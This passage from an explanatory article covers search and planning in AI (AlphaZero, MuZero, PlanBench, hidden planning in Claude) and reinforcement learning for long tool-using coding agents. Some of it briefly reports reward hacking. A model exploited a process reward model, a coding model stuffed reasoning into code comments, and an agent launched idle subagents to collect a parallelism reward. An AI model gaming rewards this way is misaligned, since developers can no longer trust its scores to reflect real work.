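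Suppose the program has visited two moves 100 times in total. Move A has a prior of 0.7, 80 visits and an average value of 0.60. Move B has a prior of 0.3, 20 visits and an average value of 0.55.

A: 0.60 + 1.255 × 0.7 × 10 / 81 = 0.708
B: 0.55 + 1.255 × 0.3 × 10 / 21 = 0.729

The program tries B next, although A has looked better so far. If the new position has a value of only 0.13, B's average drops to 0.53 and its score to 0.702. A now scores 0.709, so the next simulation goes to A.

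AlphaZero ran 800 such simulations for each move during training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so the network's guesses compensated for a much smaller search.

The search results also serve as training data. Say that the program finds a strong reply to A and ends with 200 visits to A and 600 to B. The search now recommends A with 25% and B with 75%, while the network had said 70% and 30%. Training reduces

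loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1), v is the network's prediction of it, π is each move's share of the visits, and p is the network's prior. The last term keeps the weights small. In the example, the middle term is 0.99, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network had predicted 25% and 75%. Training therefore moves the network toward the search's conclusion, and the next search starts from better guesses. AlphaZero gets a detailed target for every move this way, whereas GRPO, the method behind R1, gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

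### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero needs the rules to work out which position follows a move, and most tasks outside games come without a perfect simulator. Schrittwieser and colleagues' program, MuZero, learns a substitute, which consists of three functions:

s₀ = h(observations),  (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ),  (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

The first, h, turns the program's observations into a hidden state, a large array of numbers. Given a hidden state and an imagined action, g predicts the reward and the next hidden state. Then f supplies the priors and the value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search runs much as before, but uses g instead of the rules. MuZero checks whether moves are legal only at the current position, and learns not to expect illegal moves deeper in the search.

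During training, MuZero compares its predictions for the next five steps with the rewards it received, the results of the search and the outcome of the game. The hidden state only has to contain what the program needs to predict rewards, values and good moves, so it doesn't have to be a picture of the board.

In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero. Its learned model remained as useful as the real rules even in searches of 10 seconds, about 100 times longer than those in training. It also set a record on a collection of 57 Atari games, although extra search helped less there and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate for Atari. MuZero also played Atari games well with a single simulation, which means the network had learned much of what the search had found by the end of training.

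### Adding search to a language model

In 2023 Shunyu Yao and colleagues applied tree search to language models in *Tree of Thoughts*. The model proposes several next steps and then, in response to a separate prompt, judges how promising each one is. A search program keeps the best and abandons dead ends. In a game where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with tree search. The game suits the method because each step leaves a short list of numbers, and it's often easy to see when they can't make 24.

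Developers can train a process reward model to score each step of a solution, instead of prompting the original model for an evaluation. If the steps of one solution get probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95 of being correct, the whole solution scores about 0.81, the product of the three. Another solution with 0.99, 0.30 and 0.99 scores 0.29, and its second step is probably where it went wrong. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps to train such a model. When the model was used to pick the best of many solutions to competition problems, 78% of its choices were correct, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

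DeepSeek tried both methods while developing R1 and reported that neither worked well. It found that intermediate steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to judge. Automatic labels were poor, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. The model in training also learned to exploit the process reward model, which then needed retraining. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale RL.

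Tree search over text had too many branches. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so two moves can be played in roughly 1,200 ways. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10 billion two-token continuations. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. It also needed a value model to score unfinished answers, and DeepSeek couldn't train one good enough to reproduce AlphaZero's cycle of improvement. Search with a value model trained beforehand could still improve answers at inference.

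These are one company's results, and another team might have found better settings. Still, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to *Position* that process reward models have become less prominent since R1's success.

### Search in formal proof

Formal proof avoids most of these difficulties. A proof in the language Lean is a series of tactics, commands that transform the statement still to be proved. Lean rejects invalid tactics immediately and reports exactly what remains to be proved after a valid one. A learned model still has to predict which valid tactics will lead to a complete proof, but Lean won't accept a false proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual combination, in which RL trains a model to propose tactics and a tree search explores them and backtracks when they fail.

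Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known example. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), its network first learned to imitate steps from human-written formal proofs and then improved through RL on millions of attempts. Its search resembles AlphaZero's, with proof states in place of positions and tactics in place of moves. Unlike a move, a tactic can split a statement into several parts, all of which need proof. If the chances of proving two parts are 90% and 20%, the tactic has only about an 18% chance of success, so the search must not overrate a tactic because one part is easy. For hard problems, AlphaProof also continues training on variations of the problem, a method called test-time RL. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is silver-medal standard.

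*Aristotle* (2025) describes a successor from the company Harmonic that solved five of the six problems in 2025. It also uses Monte Carlo tree search, but the model that proposes tactics can read an informal proof first. For larger tasks, a separate reasoning process divides the work into parts for the search. Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also solved five problems that year, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Tree search is therefore a good way to use a proof checker, but models don't need it to do difficult mathematics.

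### Planning inside a chain of thought

Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, shows how a model can search in text. A robot arm moves one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on it. Suppose A is on B, C is on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. The model might propose picking up B, check the rules, and find that A is in the way. It then goes back and proposes moving A to the table first. The text records what the model has tried, much as the tree does in AlphaZero. RL can train the proposing, checking and backtracking with a single reward for the final plan, but nothing ensures that the model tries every option or tracks the blocks correctly.

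Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested whether keeping a more explicit record would help small open models plan. They gave the models files for listing unexplored states, visited states and dead ends. Seven of the eight models that could use the files were no more accurate with them than with an ordinary chain of thought.

Their results on 1,040 planning questions fit a mathematical model in which the probability of a correct answer is the product of two terms, one for each of two abilities. The first ability is working out whether an action is possible and what it changes. The second is working out which situations the robot can ever reach, and which it must pass through on any route to the goal. If the terms are 0.9 and 0.3, the probability is 0.27, and perfecting the first ability raises it only to 0.30. Larger language models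 and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second. None of the language models tested had more than 27 billion parameters, so frontier models may differ.

### Plans that don't appear in the text

A model might also plan without writing the plan down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular words or ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

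To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed it. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green", even though that didn't rhyme. This is strong evidence of planning in these examples, because the changes affected the earlier words in the line as well as the last one. However, the researchers could trace the model's workings satisfactorily for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the examples don't show how often it plans.

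Tests on open models have given mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) tests whether a model represents a later word in advance and whether that word affects the text leading up to it. It reports evidence of such planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could also predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in three model families, and more easily in larger models. But when they altered that activity, the rhyme changed only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models continued to attend to the rhyme word in the first line, so they could rhyme without a plan.

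According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), larger open models do little planning when they begin the second line and activate the rhyme near its end. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated Anthropic's intervention on open models and found that activity at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. Claude may differ from most open models, but the different methods could also explain the different results. Even the clearest case covers only one line of verse, so it does not show that models form hidden plans for long tasks.

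### PlanBench and its successors

PlanBench tests whether a model can write a complete plan that works. Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University released it in 2022. Its main test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and its disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words. A conventional planning program doesn't notice the difference. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report these results without worked examples in the prompt:

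| Solver | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| Fast Downward (planning program) | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained how to translate them back. With random strings for names, o1-preview fell further, to 37%, and it solved only 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 problems impossible, o1-preview recognised 27 of them and wrote a full plan for 54. Running o1-preview cost $42 per 100 problems, while Fast Downward took a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found the same pattern in another domain, where o1-preview solved 94% of delivery problems but 52% when they were disguised.

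Newer models do much better on much harder problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a program. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest conventional planner they tested, had 30 minutes for each task.

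| Solver | Ordinary tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The totals hide large differences between types of task. Gemini solved all 45 tasks about a worker collecting and using spanners, while the planner solved 30. Of the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and the planner solved 31.

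La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on PlanBench in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, while GPT-5.4 solved 33% alone and 100% when it translated the problems for an external planner. GPT-5.4's low score may reflect the settings more than the model's ability, since the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% across the four PlanBench tests and GPT-5.4 only 28%. A language model graded the answers, and its scores for the same Mystery Blocksworld answers varied by six points.

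PlanBench no longer challenges the best models, but planning isn't solved. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning about how objects connect and enclose one another. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the main test, scored 49.8% on planning tasks. Even at the easy level it reached 82%, compared with 99.9% for people. It also scored 59.5% on the tasks that didn't require planning, so weak spatial understanding probably accounts for much of the gap.

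### Retrieval or planning

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) raised the main objection to calling any of this planning. He argued that language models perform approximate retrieval, which means they piece together likely answers from patterns in their training data instead of working out what each action would do. GPT-4's sharp drop in performance on the disguised problems was good evidence for this, since the disguise changes only the names. Kambhampati also found that asking models to check their own plans made the results worse. He recommended using models to suggest plans and a reliable external program to check them.

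After seeing o1's results, his group modified this view and described o1 as an approximate reasoner rather than a retriever. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are harder still to explain by retrieval. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the disguise, so memory could have helped there. But with the disguise, the number of tasks it solved fell from 104 to 97 in those domains and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised. If recognition had been essential, the number should have fallen much more in the domains it never recognised.

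A model can solve long problems with a memorised procedure. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and rebuilding from the bottom always works, and Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini often does this. Finding the shortest plan is a better test of looking ahead. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with over 100 goal blocks, while conventional planners, limited to 60 seconds, failed at about 25 goal blocks. But the model solved about 58% of this set, and 21% with a shortest plan. Each tower held a single goal block, so the model could clear the towers one at a time. With two goal blocks per tower, it still solved about 58%, but only 10% with a shortest plan, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than the shortest plan.

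Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model simulates the moves in its reasoning but falls back on a less efficient method when the parts of a problem interact. That seems right, and it leaves part of Kambhampati's objection unanswered. The model has to keep track of hundreds of blocks in an arrangement it has never seen, so it isn't retrieving finished plans. But it may be applying a familiar procedure rather than searching for the best plan.

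Kambhampati and colleagues now also question whether the written reasoning means what it appears to mean. They trained small models on mazes together with records of a search algorithm solving them. Models trained with each maze paired with the record for a different maze still found correct paths. RL then raised accuracy further, even though the records the models wrote remained invalid. This shows that intermediate text can help without being a valid argument, but not that the same holds for a frontier model writing out a thousand-step plan, which can be checked move by move.

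### Whether planning needs a world model

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), from Kambhampati's group, notes that planning research has generally assumed such a model, while language models get their power mainly from finding patterns. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed systems that learn to predict the world in an abstract form, largely from sensory data such as video, and then search for actions whose predicted results best meet a goal.

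LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model predicts one token after another, so a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. But this assumes that the model can't correct a mistake, and R1-Zero became more accurate as its answers grew longer.

MuZero is good evidence that planning with a learned world model works. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) applied a similar idea to robots. After training on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

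Neither result shows that a system must have a separate world model, because a language model might develop one internally. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and changing that activity changed which moves the model predicted. Huang and colleagues found weaker evidence of this in planning. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity judged candidate answers correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own stated judgements.

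The planning tests can't settle the argument with LeCun, because their prompts state exactly what every action does. A model that plans well on them has shown that it can apply a world model written in text. LeCun thinks training on text is insufficient for planning when the rules aren't given, such as when a robot handling an unfamiliar object has to predict what will happen.

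## Training on long tasks with tools

An agent that fixes software gathers the information it needs as it works, and it may take hundreds of actions before the result is checked. Developers can train it with much the same RL method they use for mathematics, but each attempt takes longer and costs more, and it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which actions helped.

### One bug fix as a training attempt

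Suppose a booking program crashes whenever a stay includes 29 February. To turn this bug into a training task, a developer puts the program's code from before the fix into a container, an isolated software environment. The model gets the bug report and a set of tools. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding company Cursor, lists tools for reading and editing files, running commands, and searching the code and the web.

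The model might first search for the code that handles dates. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then opens a file, writes a short script that reproduces the crash, changes four lines and runs the existing tests. One test fails because another part of the program relied on the old behaviour, so the model changes that part too and runs the tests again. If x is the task, a an action and y a tool's response, the probability of the next action is

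π_θ(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

This is the policy from mathematical RL, except that much of the text it depends on now comes from the tools.

When the model stops, the environment runs hidden tests. Those that failed before the human programmers' fix must now pass, and those that passed before it must still pass, so the model can't fix the crash by breaking something else. In the simplest setup, which *OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes, the model receives one reward at the end, based on whether it succeeded. Developers also limit the length of each attempt. *Li²SAO* (2026) sets the limit at 300 turns or one hour, whichever comes first.

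If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. In the version of the formula in *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, every token the model wrote then gets an advantage of +0.75 if its attempt passed and −0.25 if it failed. The update skips the tools' output.

Unlike standard GRPO, this version does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Cursor also dropped that step because it exaggerates trivial differences. If seven attempts score 1.00 and the eighth scores 0.99 for slightly untidy code, dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0.

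### Rewards that rarely come

Groups in which every attempt fails are as useless here as in mathematics, but each failed attempt may take an hour instead of a few minutes. Fine-tuning before RL and choosing tasks of suitable difficulty help here too. Cursor, for example, used more hard tasks late in training and judged difficulty partly by how many turns the model needed.

Another remedy is to reward progress or good habits along the way. Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for bad tool use, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It had to keep adjusting them, because the model at one point began to put long chains of thought in code comments, and at another to use only the terminal. It also charged the model for effort, using the formula

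C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of effort cost 2 points, but three more units after the 99th cost only 0.3. The model therefore has a strong reason to be quick on an easy task and little reason to give up on a long one.

A model can also collect intermediate rewards without solving the task. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, had to guard against this when it trained a model to delegate work to subagents, which are separate model instances with their own instructions and context. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the reward as

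r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last term measures success on the whole task. With that term alone, the main agent tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot added r_parallel, a reward for starting subagents. But this encouraged the agent to start many subagents with nothing useful to do. A third term, r_finish, counteracts that by rewarding completed subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end of training only success on the whole task was rewarded.

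### Which action earned the reward

In the booking example, the script that reproduced the crash was probably more useful than the fifth file the model opened, but both get +0.75. Many developers accept this and rely on averaging over many attempts, as in mathematics. Averaging works less well on long tasks, because each attempt contains more irrelevant actions and developers can run fewer attempts.

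A critic, the same kind of network as PPO's value model, can assign credit more precisely by estimating the chance of success after each action. If the estimate rises from 30% to 60% when the model reproduces the crash, that action deserves credit even if the attempt later fails. *T1* (2026) describes an agent trained this way for terminal tasks. The agent solved 78% of medium tasks and 33% of hard ones on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 56% and 20% for its base model. These gains come from the whole training recipe, so they don't show how much the critic contributed. Training also took a lot of compute, since the agent and the critic each had 122 billion parameters.

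Developers can measure an action's value directly by continuing the task several times from the point just after it. If three of four continuations succeed after one action and only one of four succeeds after another, the first action's estimated success rate is higher by 0.5. *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026) uses this method on a three-stage process. With 100 actions, four continuations of each would require 400 partial attempts, so developers of coding agents would have to limit the method to a few important points.

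Subagents make training harder because the main agent can plan well and still fail when a subagent makes a mistake. Moonshot trained only the main agent and left the subagents' weights fixed, treating their reports like any other tool output. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) summarises a different approach, Context-Folding, from ByteDance and Carnegie Mellon University. This method gives each subtask roughly the reward of the whole task, adjusted by up to 0.2 depending on whether the work stayed within its assignment.

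Even the way software averages agents' records can distort credit. Suppose a main agent writes 50,000 tokens and nine subagents write 1,000 each. If every agent's record counts equally, the main agent gets a tenth of the weight although it wrote 85% of the text. *QwenGyre* (2026) warns of this effect and concludes that developers must specify which agents and tokens count, and by how much.

### Keeping expensive chips busy

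In the simplest form of RL, the model finishes a batch of attempts before training updates its weights. If most attempts take ten minutes and one takes an hour, most of the chips sit idle for 50 minutes. Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) pointed out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that longer tasks therefore slow down every round of training.

Asynchronous training avoids the wait by having one group of chips keep generating attempts while another updates the weights. Finished attempts go into a queue. The system in the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) queues attempts from several versions of the model at once. Generation can need much more hardware than training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists up to 8,576 chips for generating attempts and 1,920 for training, in a system that processed more than 80 million attempts.

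The disadvantage is that attempts go out of date. An attempt may begin with version 40 of the model and finish when training has reached version 46, so it shows what an older model would do. Z.ai discards an attempt if the oldest version that contributed to it is too far behind. This is most likely to remove the longest attempts, which are also the ones developers most want the model to learn from. Z.ai also compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and ignores the token if the ratio is too far above or below 1. For example, a token whose probability has risen from 20% to 50% has a ratio of 2.5 and would probably be ignored.

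Cursor reduces the problem by updating the model in the middle of an attempt, so the later actions come from newer weights. Its model has about a trillion parameters, but each update changes them so little that the compressed difference is only a few gigabytes. This let Cursor generate attempts in data centres in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster.

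Long attempts also give the software more time to fail. If a container crashes, a reward of zero would teach the model to avoid actions that may have been good. Z.ai excludes attempts that crash this way and replaces them with copies of valid ones from the same group, or drops the group if too few valid attempts remain.

Many companies also want to train a model inside the scaffold that customers will use, which may be a closed product that changes often. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a gateway that passes requests between the agent and the model, while the agent's side of the system records what happened. The training software doesn't depend on how the scaffold works internally.

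### When the history outgrows the context window

A model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once. At 2,000 tokens per action and response, 100 actions use 200,000 tokens, about the limit for GLM-5. Performance can suffer before the window is full, and Z.ai saw accuracy fall substantially beyond about 100,000 tokens.

Old tool results take up much of this space. Z.ai replaced all but the five most recent with a short note that the result had been omitted, while keeping the model's earlier reasoning and actions. This raised GLM-5's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, from 55.3% to 62.0% without further training. The agent could presumably repeat a search if it needed an old result.

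Cursor's model writes a summary when its context fills up and continues from there. RL trains the summaries too, because all the text the model writes in an attempt shares the final reward. If a summary omits that a second file depends on the old date format, the attempt will probably fail, and training makes such summaries less likely. Cursor found that these summaries led to fewer errors than a separate summarising prompt and used far fewer tokens.

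DeepSeek chose a larger context window for V4, with room for a million tokens. Its earlier V3.2 model discarded its reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, and then had to work out the same things again. V4 keeps that reasoning, according to a passage from DeepSeek's report that *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces.

Subagents can also save context, because the main agent needs to read only their conclusions, and they save time if they work in parallel. Suppose the main agent takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 20 steps, and one step to combine their results. The total is 44 steps, but the user waits for only 22. Moonshot limits the number of steps the user waits for during training, so starting more subagents helps only if it shortens the longest branch. On broad searches, parallel work cut the waiting time by a factor of up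 to 4.5 and raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0%. Moonshot's website for Kimi gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

Summaries and subagents split an attempt into branches that share a beginning, and a simple training program processes that beginning again for every branch. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), training on the whole tree of branches at once was up to 6.2 times faster.

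### Why small errors matter, and why agents survive them

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. Small gains in per-step accuracy therefore matter as much in long tasks with tools as in long proofs.

But this calculation treats every error as fatal, and the agent in the booking example made one and fixed it after a test failed. If an agent makes an error in a share e of its steps and repairs a share c of those errors, its chance of finishing n steps with no unrepaired error is

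(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, repairing half of its errors raises its chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as making a tenth as many errors. Errors also tend to cluster in certain attempts, so more attempts are free of errors than if errors were independent. Recovery takes extra steps, however, and some errors can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

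John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that he expected better models to recover from errors more easily and to need little data to learn how. Developers now train this skill directly. Z.ai keeps mistakes in its fine-tuning examples but excludes them from the loss, so the model learns to correct them without learning to make them. RL has a similar effect whenever a model makes a mistake during an attempt but recovers and passes. T1 averaged 94 turns on Terminal-Bench, compared with 41 for its base model, and still solved more tasks, so the extra turns were not merely extra chances to fail.

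### How environments are built and bought

Somebody has to build a working environment for each kind of task, whereas pretraining could start with existing text written by people. Each environment must respond quickly, survive crashes and keep the agent away from outside systems. Cursor runs each attempt in its own virtual machine, can start more than 500 virtual machines a second, and filters their internet access.

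Code is a popular source of training tasks because public repositories contain both bugs and fixes. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (AJ Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis newsletter analysis, describes SWE-rebench, a public project that began with 450,000 proposed code changes. The project used software to select those with tests and a clear description, and a language model to work out how to install each program. It then checked that at least one test failed before the human fix, and that the fix made all the failing tests pass and broke nothing else. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes. Z.ai built more than 10,000 such environments in nine programming languages, and DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for V3.2.

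Models can also create the tasks. SWE-smith put bugs into working programs and kept those that made at least one test fail. For terminal tasks, Z.ai had one model suggest ideas, an agent turn them into containers with tests, and another agent look for faults and shortcuts. More than 90% of the containers could be built, but a task that installs correctly can still have a test that accepts a wrong solution.

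For office and shopping tasks, AI companies buy copies of real websites where an agent can practise without placing real orders. Kourabi and Patel put the usual price at about $20,000 per site and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, a hundred sites would cost $2 million, a small expense for OpenAI, especially since it can reuse them for later models. More than 35 companies sell environments, and Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with over a dozen.

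Total spending is much less certain. Kourabi and Patel estimate annual revenue of close to $1 billion for Surge, which supplies experts to write and grade tasks, and report more than $1.4 billion for its rival Scale AI in 2024. Both figures include sales of other kinds of training data. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, Scale's head of product for agents, said that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This is one supplier's account of its own business, but it fits the growth in the number of sellers.

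### General skill or a longer list of skills

Companies could eventually stop buying environments if training in a few hundred of them made a model good at office work in general. If the training only taught those particular tasks, companies would need environments for every new profession and program. Rane, whose company sells environments, sees some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations".

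In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, described a future in which AI is extremely good at everything people put into a training environment but still disappoints in the real world. He thought this unlikely because RL already generalises in practice. Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, considered it a plausible way for progress to fall short, and added that weak judgement and poor self-checking hold current models back.

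According to a fuller account of the conversation in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, Schulman said that training on a task reliably improves performance on it, while wider generalisation is hard to predict. Yet many of the most important advances came from generalisation that nobody had good reason to expect, including generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. Charlie O'Neill, of the AI infrastructure company Baseten, spoke of "horizon generalization", in which skill carries over to tasks of a different length. He thought it helped explain why progress in RL looks steady even though a model's success rate on a single task may jump from 0.5% to 90%.

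Their forecasts reflect how far they expect skills to transfer to other tasks. O'Neill thought AI was about a year away from doing a remote office worker's job if the work had good software interfaces, and about two years away if the AI had to use a browser. Millidge said three years, because real jobs contain many unusual tasks. Those tasks would hardly matter if training on common ones easily produced general skill.

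Alex Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, are more sceptical about the model itself. They call constantly adding environments a brute-force approach, and say companies need it because models are poor at combining familiar skills to solve unfamiliar problems. The experiments with search trees and hash maps described earlier are consistent with this. They propose a better scaffold that divides an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces, so that the system as a whole can generalise even if the model alone does not. For example, a model trained to check one page of a contract could then handle 1,000 pages, because each call would still involve a single page.

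Developers' results are evidence of some transfer, but few of them separate it from other causes of good scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites the model's good scores on two outside tests of tool use as evidence of excellent generalisation. The scores show that V4 can work outside DeepSeek's own scaffolds, but they don't show how different the test tasks were from the training tasks.

Moonshot made a more direct comparison by testing Kimi K2.5 on text before and after RL on visual tasks such as counting objects and reading charts. Scores rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, from 84.3% to 86.4% on the science test GPQA Diamond, and from 56.7% to 58.9% on a test with long documents. The visual training at least did no harm, but the gain on GPQA Diamond amounts to about four questions, and it's hard to attribute the gains to the images without a second copy of the model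 that was trained for equally long on something else.

Cursor's results may be the most informative, because Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5. Cursor tested both models in its own scaffold:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own engineering work) | 36.0% | 61.3% | 25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% | 14.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (bug fixes in public code) | 65.1% | 73.7% | 8.6 |

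The gain is largest on the work Cursor designed its training to match. CursorBench tasks have short, vague descriptions and typically require changes to 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the public bug-fixing tests. Some of the improvement seems to come from familiarity with the scaffold. Moonshot reported 50.8% and 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on the two public tests in its own setup, which would reduce the gains to 10.9 and 0.7 points. Cursor had also pretrained the model further on code, so RL can't account for all of the improvement.

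These figures suggest that skill carries over to similar work, but less so as the work differs more from the training tasks. All three tests involve software, however, so they don't show whether the model's ability changed in other fields, such as accounting. The companies buy environments in many fields, which fits these results if they expect to need training in each one. But they would do the same if they hoped that variety alone would produce general skill.

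## Models that learn from problems and answers they generate

Much of the cost of building an environment comes from writing tasks and ways to check them. Researchers have tried to avoid that cost by having models produce their own training material. Their methods all generate attempts, check them, keep or reward those that pass, train the model on the result, and repeat.

A model that trained on everything it wrote would learn nothing about the world, so the training process has to add something. A verifier can add information, as when a Python interpreter runs a program the model has written and returns an output the model may not have predicted. An environment can supply facts that the model never had. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one copy of a model writes questions and another learns to answer them, both using a search engine. Extra compute can also improve on a model's first guess, as AlphaZero's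 tree search did, by working out consequences of what the model already contains without adding outside facts.

### Writing solutions to given problems

In STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, people supply problems with their final answers, and the model writes the reasoning. Software keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer. When the model gets a problem wrong, STaR gives it the answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. Training then starts again from the original model, using the reasoning collected so far. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes STaR as one of the first methods of this kind for reasoning, and OpenAI's o1 as one of the first models to apply the idea at scale.

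STaR is a form of expert iteration, also called rejection fine-tuning. In each round, the model writes several solutions y to each problem x, and those that pass the check form a set D. Training minimises

loss = −(1/|D|) × Σ ln π_θ(y | x)

over the solutions in D. This is closely related to the policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. Unlike GRPO, expert iteration ignores failures, which wastes information but is safer when the checker sometimes rejects correct work. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, chose it for that reason, because their proof checker never accepts a wrong program but can't confirm every correct one. They also kept at most one solution per problem. Otherwise, a problem the model solves in nine of ten attempts would get nine times the weight of one it solves once.

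A model eventually has little left to learn from a fixed set of problems. Wilf and colleagues used expert iteration to train a model of 3 billion parameters on 274 programming problems. The trained model solved 34% of them in one attempt, compared with 24% for a method that only used prompting, but both solved 63% within ten attempts. As in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, training made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve.

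### Grading its own answers

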